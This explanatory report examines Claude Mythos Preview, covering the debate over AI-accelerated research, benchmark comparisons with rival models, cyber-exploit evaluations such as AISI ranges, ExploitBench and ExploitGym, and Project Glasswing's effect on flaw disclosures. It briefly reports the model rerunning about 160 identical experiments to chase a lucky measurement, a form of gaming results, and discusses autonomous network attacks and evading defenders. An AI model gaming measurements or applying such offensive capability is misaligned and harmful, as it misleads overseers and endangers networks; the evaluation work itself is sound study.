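One alarming explanation for the jump would have been that Claude had started to speed up AI research, because each model could then help build the next one faster. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this, which the company would reach if AI automation roughly doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had made them without significant help from AI. This was Anthropic's most direct evidence, but it could not publish the details without revealing its research to competitors. Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the jump was not evidence of how much Mythos Preview itself would help research.

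In a survey, Anthropic's technical employees estimated on average that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, by the same calculation, which depends on an assumption outsiders cannot check about how much extra work speeds up research. Some employees had credited the model with major discoveries in its first weeks. Anthropic investigated and found that the model's contributions were real but smaller than those employees had thought.

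Anthropic gave the most weight to its day-to-day experience of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. In one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Of 18 employees in another survey, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

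Mowshowitz argued for a more ordinary explanation, that Mythos was above the trend because Anthropic had worked out how to make good use of a larger model. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, supports this because it landed almost exactly on the old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took the gap between the two models as a rough measure of what the extra size had added. The comparison doesn't rule out other research advances, and Anthropic has not said how much size contributed.

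### Measured against other companies

Anthropic's trend line contains only Claude models, so it cannot show whether the whole field had sped up. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of that line. The post also estimates the model's score on Epoch AI's public index and compares it with models from every company, which reduces the lead to one or two months. The uncertainty ranges run from one month behind to about four and a half months ahead.

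Even that lead may come from the choice of dates. The estimate uses the general release date for other models but the system card date for Mythos Preview. The public couldn't use any Mythos-class model until two months later, a delay long enough to cancel the estimated lead.

Mowshowitz reports a similar analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the comparison was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but that Claude models were best compared with each other. Earlier Claude models had scored lower on the index than their practical usefulness suggested. If Mythos had the same weaknesses and still came out ahead, its real improvement was larger than the index showed.

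Mythos Preview was a step change for Anthropic, whose customers would have noticed a large improvement over Opus 4.6, but it was at most slightly ahead of the expected pace of progress for the AI industry as a whole.

Few outsiders could test the model. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems work on their own, measures a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a human expert takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the model had apparently reached this test's limit too.

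Another outside group, which Anthropic did not name, gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five main insights behind the solution, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to reach those four. They called the model a significant step up, although it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

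### How soon rivals caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched some of Mythos Preview's scores within a month. It got 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, just above Mythos Preview's 82.0%. A more powerful version, GPT-5.5 Pro, beat Mythos Preview on BrowseComp by 90.1% to 86.9%. On ArxivMath, which draws its problems from recent mathematics research, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% and Mythos Preview 68.7%.

On other tests Mythos Preview kept a clear lead. At the time of Anthropic's June comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, 19 points behind, and 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, 15 points behind. Whether OpenAI had caught up by then therefore depended on the task. A company might have seen little difference between the two models when using them to operate its servers, but a large difference when using them to repair complicated faults.

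By June, several of the original tests left little room for improvement. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 99.8% on the olympiad. SWE-bench Pro left a little more room, with Mythos 5 at 80.3%. Most of these tests are of limited use for the best models of late 2026, and harder ones have replaced them. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a newer programming test, Fable 5 led in June with only 29.3%, against 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5.

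General release only partly solved the problem of outside testing. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the safeguards caused about 8% of the tasks in its main index to go to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, so testers had to decide whether to count those answers.

### A higher level, then a faster pace

At first, the models that followed Mythos Preview looked like company A in the example. Opus 4.8 was on the old trend line, like Opus 4.7 before it, and on 28 May Anthropic (2026) still described Mythos Preview as its most capable model. Mythos 5 then scored 161.3 on the AECI, 2.4 points more than the best version of Mythos Preview. The old pace would have added about 2.5 points in the two months between them. Anthropic described its progress as the old trend line "shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump".

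METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but METR judged the advance "roughly on-trend". The tasks were not hard enough to find the model's limits, so METR also relied on some information from Anthropic.

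In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1 points, becoming the first Opus model above the old trend line. Its score differed from Mythos 5's by far less than the margin of error. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration but called the evidence inconclusive.

By autumn the evidence had shifted towards company B. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that earlier outside testers had not seen. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

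The ratio of 1.9 is close to Anthropic's lowest ratio from April, 1.86, but it is based on several more months of models. It includes the Mythos Preview jump. A rate of 1.9 means about 11 extra months of progress in a year. The jump was worth five to seven months on Anthropic's own trend, so it could account for roughly half of the extra progress. The rest suggests that the pace had also increased.

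METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of how it built Mythos Preview, because people could have made the advances behind that model and then used it to work faster on its successors. METR was very uncertain about both the pace and AI's share of it. Outsiders cannot check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

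METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers a computer can check. It based this judgment mainly on an exercise in speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic.

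## What tests found about hacking ability

In the leaked draft, Anthropic called Claude Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". On 7 April the company published results from its own hacking tests, and outside groups soon published theirs. "Cyber capabilities" covers both finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. The evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead at writing exploits is strong, but the evidence that it was far ahead at finding flaws is much weaker.

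### Anthropic's own tests

Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 had turned the Firefox flaws it found into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more attempts. They did not publish the exact number of attempts, but if it was again several hundred, the success rate rose from under 1% to 20% or more.

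These exploits would not have let a criminal take over an ordinary user's computer. Mozilla had already patched the flaws in Firefox 148, and the test used only the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, without some of the browser's defences. Anthropic said that the model's exploits for previously unknown browser flaws worked with all defences on, and that its staff had helped make some of them more severe. These exploits were one of its reasons for withholding the model, but it gave no details because nobody had patched the flaws yet.

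Another of Anthropic's tests uses about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs to see whether they crash. A model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts data from outside. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model causes on a scale of 1 to 5. Grade 5 is a complete control-flow hijack, in which the model can decide what the program does next.

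Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes in the two lowest grades, one at grade 3, and no complete hijacks. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten complete hijacks, all in fully patched programs. Ten hijacks in 7,000 attempts is a success rate of only 0.14%, but an attacker who can make that many attempts may need just one success.

The model also failed at some tasks. It found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did better when it started with the access of a logged-in user, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to take full control of the machine. It also found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual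 machines apart, but couldn't write a working exploit for it.

Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. They did not say how often this worked. If this result is typical, the model's effect on unskilled attackers could matter more than its effect on experts, who can already write exploits.

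### Findings that outsiders could not check

Anthropic said it had found thousands of further flaws of high or critical severity. When it announced the model, developers had patched less than 1% of the flaws it had found, so Anthropic kept the details secret. This was the responsible choice, but it meant readers had to take the most impressive claims largely on trust.

Anthropic paid security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if the rest of the reports were equally good, the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic sends reviewers the flaws it considers most severe first, so the 198 reports were probably not a random sample, and the model's ratings could be less reliable for the others.

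Anthropic also published hashes of some of its secret reports and exploits. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developer. Readers can then calculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the document in April. Until then, a hash shows only that some document exists, not that the exploit in it works.

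Tests on unknown flaws have one big advantage over most general benchmarks, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had discovered when it was trained.

### The British government's simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, got access to Mythos Preview and published its results separately. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

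Each puzzle tests a narrow skill. To test whether a model can carry out a long attack, AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

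AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, the same one Project Glasswing partners were using. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulates an industrial control system, and the earlier version had got stuck in the office part of its network.

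Ten attempts are too few to show that going from 3 successes to 6 reflects a doubling of ability. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, a true rate *p* fits if it differs from 0.3 by no more than 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10), where the square root measures how much the observed share typically varies by chance. This gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%.

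A true success rate of 45% would fit both results. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts, but that result fits a true rate as high as 28%. The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview had improved on Opus 4.6, because it counts progress in every attempt, including one that stopped at step 25.

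The ranges are also easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders. In a real company, security software might raise an alarm when one computer starts exploring the others, and an employee might then disconnect it. In AISI's test, the model could set off alarms without consequences. It also started inside the network, so it did not have to break in.

Even slightly alert defenders could often stop a long attack. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, an attacker who otherwise made no mistakes would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time (0.95^32). The 5% is made up, and a model could learn to be more discreet, but the example shows why a model that succeeds on the range might still fail against a bank. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not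 tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI's tests may also underestimate the model. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance kept improving as the token budget rose to that limit, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens could expect better results.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two academic benchmarks released in May 2026 compare Mythos Preview with more of its competitors. Both measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw, so neither tests the ability to find flaws.

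*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome and several other browsers. Each model received the patch for each flaw, as if it were attacking users who had not yet installed the fix. V8's usual defences stayed on.

Lee and Brumley divide an exploit into 16 achievements, which run from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and reading forbidden memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. An automated checker verifies each achievement, so a model can't pass by wrongly claiming that its exploit works. For example, the checker hides a random number in memory that the model should not be able to reach, and gives credit only if the exploit returns that number.

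Mythos Preview built a complete exploit for 18 of the 41 flaws, with three attempts at each. None of the eight public models built one under the same conditions, although GPT-5.5 built one when it used OpenAI's own programming tool. Nearly all the models could reach the faulty code, but most failed at V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw. Mythos Preview got past it for 21 flaws, GPT-5.5 for two and the others for none.

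An average attempt with Mythos Preview cost $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5, but a larger budget alone would probably not have closed the gap in results. Lee and Brumley limited every model to 300 turns, and the unsuccessful models often stopped well before that. One of the exploits impressed Lee. It used an approach that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

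*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the researchers gave each model an input that triggers it and two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. They first ran the tasks with some standard defences switched off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on.

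| Model | ExploitBench, complete exploits (of 41) | ExploitGym, defences off (of 898) | ExploitGym, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 looks much closer to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym than on ExploitBench. With the defences off, it exploited about three quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview, and it did better on the Linux kernel, by 22 to 12. Wang and colleagues count an exploit only if it uses the assigned flaw. The models often found and used a different one instead, and if those exploits count too, Mythos Preview leads by only 226 to 210. With the defences on, which is closer to a real attack, Mythos Preview exploited more than twice as many of the assigned flaws as GPT-5.5.

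A longer time limit helped Mythos Preview but not its predecessor, Opus 4.6. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 had almost all of its successes in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well after two hours.

Anthropic staff ran the Mythos Preview trials on both benchmarks, and some Anthropic employees are among ExploitGym's authors, as are employees of OpenAI and Google. Cheng and colleagues wrote that all models received identical prompts in ExploitGym, but Wang and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Nobody has published a version of the test without that file, so its effect is unknown.

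A Claude model was also the only judge of whether Mythos Preview had used the assigned flaw. When Wang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human experts on 58 exploits, it was wrong twice, both times giving credit where the experts would not have. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not count, which is too few to explain its lead over GPT-5.5.

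### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Within two days of the April announcement, a competitor argued that Anthropic was exaggerating how exclusive its model's abilities were. Stanislav Fort is the founder of Aisle, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took two flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant pieces of code to eight small or cheap models.

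All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. Only one model fully explained a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A second explained part of it, and a third, which had done well on the FreeBSD code, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort concluded that no single model was best at security, and that the system around the model mattered more than the model.

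But Fort gave the models a lot of help. They received the exact function that contained the flaw, often with a hint about what to consider, while Mythos Preview had to search the whole codebase. Fort acknowledged this, and argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search for the model anyway.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after it had been repaired. Fort tested this and published the results. Most of the models did poorly, and in 13 of 19 runs the models reported the repaired flaw as if it were still there.

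False alarms matter a lot when a model searches a whole program. If a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain flaws, a model that catches all ten but also flags 20% of the safe functions will produce about 2,000 reports. Only one in 200 would be real, and programmers would soon stop reading them. Fort responds that the surrounding system should filter out the mistakes, and Anthropic does something similar by having a second copy of Mythos Preview check each report.

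David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, set a harder version of Fort's task. They gave three models the whole file containing a flaw instead of just the flawed function. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, was in a 179-line routine within a 4,461-line file. They chose six flaws that public evidence linked to Mythos, and each model had three attempts at each flaw, for a total of 54.

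Only six attempts found the right flaw. GPT-5.5 made five of them and a Claude model made one, while the Chinese model Kimi K2 never succeeded. None of the models found the OpenBSD flaw. The models usually reported something, but they settled too early on another suspicious-looking part of the file. Together with Fort's results, this suggests that cheap models can often recognise a flaw when someone points them to it, but that choosing where to look is much harder.

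The Claude result may be weak evidence about the Claude models of 2026. David and Gervais call the model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give, claude-opus-4-20250514, appears to belong to Opus 4, from May 2025.

They also did not test Mythos Preview. Their 54 attempts cost about $152 in total, while Anthropic spent just under $20,000 running its system about a thousand times on OpenBSD. Those runs found the famous flaw and several dozen other problems. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in each run, it has a 3% chance of finding it in three runs and is almost certain to find it in a thousand. So GPT-5.5's failure in three attempts does not show that it would have failed with Anthropic's budget.

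For the same reason, Anthropic's success doesn't show that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaw. The company did not report what Opus 4.6 would have found in OpenBSD for the same $20,000. David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence does not show how much of the success came from the model's ability and how much from the search system and the money behind it.

Some security specialists had already got useful results without Mythos. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how Niels Provos replicated findings like those of Mythos by connecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to a harness, software that lets a model run code, use tools and remember earlier work. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), security expert Venables said that companies that panicked about not getting Mythos found plenty of flaws with ordinary GPT,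 Claude or Gemini models. Using ordinary models is good advice for a company with thousands of undiscovered flaws, but these results don't show whether Mythos would have found more.

Comparisons under the same conditions suggest that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws, though its lead was much smaller than at exploiting them. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, every model had one attempt at each entry point, and Mythos Preview caused about twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. The security company XBOW also had ten experts test the model, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that they found it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. It did less well on tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. XBOW added that letting a system based on GPT-5.5 work for longer often gave equal or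 better results for less money.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews most of this evidence and reaches a similar conclusion. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but thought earlier models were already very good too. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, it found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Both could save programmers a lot of time, because people still have to check what the models report.

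The sceptics therefore have a good case against the idea that defenders could do little without Mythos, but they have not refuted Anthropic's claim about exploits. Fort asked the small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got some plausible plans, but did not require them to write a working exploit, and accepted that Mythos stood out at this. Fort replied that defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, not exploit them. That is reassuring for defenders who lack Mythos, but it doesn't address what attackers could do with such a model.

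### How long Mythos stayed ahead

When Anthropic wrote the draft in March, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-5.4. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview later exploited almost three times as many flaws as GPT-5.4 with the defences off, and 15 times as many with them on. "Far ahead" was therefore a fair description of its ability to write exploits, at least compared with public models.

GPT-5.5 reduced Mythos Preview's lead within a month of the April announcement. It finished AISI's simulated company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. According to Epoch AI, several early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy to show a difference between the two models, which some commentators had concluded were equally good. Epoch AI's index of about 15 security tests, most of them about exploits, put the version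 of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners used about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

By the summer, OpenAI had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol was "competitive with" Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* gives OpenAI's figures as 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. These percentages probably measure average progress through the 16 achievements, because Mythos Preview completed exploits for only 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44%.

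OpenAI then overtook both Mythos models with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. On CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of long attack scenarios from the testing company Irregular, Mythos Preview had succeeded 29.2% of the time and Mythos 5 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 59% for the new model and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still could not solve any of the hardest challenges in another Irregular benchmark, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

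OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above the "High" rating GPT-5.3-Codex received in February. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had made a similar claim about Mythos Preview five months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with stronger protections against misuse.

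The perfect score on ExploitBench probably overstates what GPT-6 Astra can do with a new flaw. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that relays OpenAI's figures, says the model scored 39.0% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model's training data may have included explanations of the older ones, which people have had longer to publish. Mythos Preview could have had the same advantage on the original 41 flaws, but not on the unknown flaws Anthropic had it search for.

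## Whether the head start helped defenders

Anthropic wrote in the leaked draft that early access would let defenders strengthen their software before a wave of AI-driven attacks. By late 2026, companies with Mythos Preview were disclosing far more flaws than before, and attackers were using AI more. There is still little evidence on whether the extra repairs stopped any attacks.

### The race from discovery to installation

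Finding a flaw does not protect anyone by itself. Someone has to check that the flaw is real and report it to the software's developer, who then has to write, test and release a patch. Users then have to install it.

Attackers can exploit a flaw at any point between its discovery and the moment users install the fix. Suppose Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a video player. Before anyone checks the report, a criminal may find the same flaw independently or read about it by breaking into the developer's bug tracker. After the developer releases a patch, the criminal can use it to locate the flaw and attack people who have not updated.

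Faster discovery therefore helps only if the later stages keep up. Suppose the volunteers who maintain the player can fix 30 flaws a month and usually receive 20 reports. If AI raises that to 200 reports, monthly repairs will rise only from 20 to 30, and the backlog will grow by 170 a month. But the volunteers can fix the 30 worst flaws first, so the extra reports are more useful than the increase in repairs alone would indicate.

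The other 170 flaws were already in the player, so finding them does not endanger users unless the list leaks. But the head start will not have helped with these flaws if attackers get a comparable model before the volunteers fix them.

### Anthropic's progress reports

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. These companies had paid staff repairing their own code.

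Open-source projects were slower to fix flaws, because many rely on volunteers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had patched 75. Some developers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since it was still early in the 90 days that developers usually get before a flaw is made public.

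More patches came, but reports came much faster. The table combines figures from May with those that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
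| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, reports rose by about 3,500 and patches by about 530, or one patch for every six or seven new reports. The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November total, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

The patched share is probably somewhat too low. Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. The company also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some are presumably false alarms that need no patch. When outside security firms checked Claude's findings, they confirmed that 94% were real.

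Checking is slow too. By November those firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and Anthropic called human review the limiting step. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, calculated about five months into the programme that developers had fixed just 0.8% of Anthropic's findings. That figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because developers had not yet received most of the findings it counts.

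Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that developers had patched, so it is consistent with so few patches. If a team patches 12 flaws in two weeks each and never starts on another 88, its average is still two weeks.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. His objection is strongest for the 10,000 serious flaws, because most were in partners' products and Anthropic's public dashboard covers only open-source software.

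### Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms

The best independent evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which uses public records of each disclosed flaw, its date and the company whose product it affects. Because other AI models were improving at the same time, comparing the number of disclosures before and after April 2026 could not isolate the effect of Mythos Preview. Mosk also needed data from the same months for companies without access to the model.

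Chinese firms fitted this description. Anthropic had barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from all its models in September 2025, seven months before it launched Project Glasswing. Mosk compared 267 Chinese firms with 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic bars Russian firms too, but including them added only ten flaws, so the results are essentially about China.

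The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while Chinese firms go from 4 to 6. The Glasswing firm's disclosures have tripled and the Chinese firms' have grown by half, so the estimated effect of access is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, a doubling. Mosk estimated this for all the firms at once with the equation

log(1 + *N*) = *firm* + *month* + *β* × *access* + *error*

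Here *N* is the number of flaws in one firm's products that became public in one month. The *firm* term is that firm's usual level, and the *month* term accounts for changes that affected every firm. *Access* is 1 once a firm has joined Glasswing and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the effect of joining. Adding 1 to *N* lets the equation handle months without disclosures.

The estimate of *β* was 0.784, which means that disclosures by Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). That is about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of a previous average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Mosk also found large increases in disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so the model was finding more than the kind of flaw that makes a program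 crash.

### Selection and other explanations

Anthropic picked some of the largest American software makers as partners rather than choosing at random, and these firms differ from a Chinese router company in many ways. Size alone does not bias the comparison, because the method measures each firm against its own past. But the result would be misleading if the Glasswing firms had been about to pull ahead even without the head start.

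Mosk found no sign of this. The two groups had followed similar trends before the partners got access, and a test using a false launch date of April 2025 showed no effect. China already requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. Tighter rules in April 2026 could have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison, but such a change is unlikely because Chinese firms' disclosures rose after the launch.

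The effect of Mythos Preview is harder to separate from that of other American AI, because Chinese firms could not use Opus 4.6 either. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from Opus 4.6's release in February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China. That comparison ends in May, before the largest increases, and some of the 26 firms may have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic gave access to.

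According to the records of who found each flaw, the average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff to 32. This is the clearest sign of Mythos Preview's effect, but it accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports credited to outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54 a month, and Mosk says outside researchers had to rely on public models. "More than doubled" therefore fairly describes what happened to these firms relative to Chinese ones, but it probably overstates what Mythos Preview alone added.

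### Outside researchers looked elsewhere

Many software companies pay bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report valid flaws. Once a company's own staff can find flaws with Mythos Preview, an outsider searching the same code is more likely to report a flaw the company already knows about and earn nothing.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited for reporting a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and were as likely as before to be active in any given month. Total outside reports to Glasswing firms still rose, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024.

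If Mosk's explanation is right, Project Glasswing indirectly helped companies outside it, because experienced researchers had more time for those companies' products. But the effect per person was small, about one fewer flaw in Glasswing firms' code every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had concentrated on those firms. Part of the decline may also be the continuation of a drift that began in 2025.

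### Did the firms fix flaws in time?

Mosk found that repairs were no slower. One test used flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro. The programme records when it tells a developer about a flaw and when the developer fixes it. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. In another test, organisations such as Debian and Red Hat, which package Linux software for users, still took a median of one day to pass on fixes for Glasswing flaws.

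These tests cover only publicly known flaws. Together, the 13 firms were disclosing about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. A company could fix every flaw it disclosed on schedule and still know of thousands more that it hadn't disclosed. Mosk acknowledges this and suggests that repair may become the main constraint, rather than discovery.

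The results on attacks are encouraging but weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the Glasswing firms with the 26 large firms outside China.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers use can fall even if the number they use stays the same. Suppose companies disclose 500 flaws a month and attackers use seven, or 1.4%. If companies then disclose 600 more that no attacker is using, the share falls to about 0.6%. Mosk concluded that the actual share fell for this reason.

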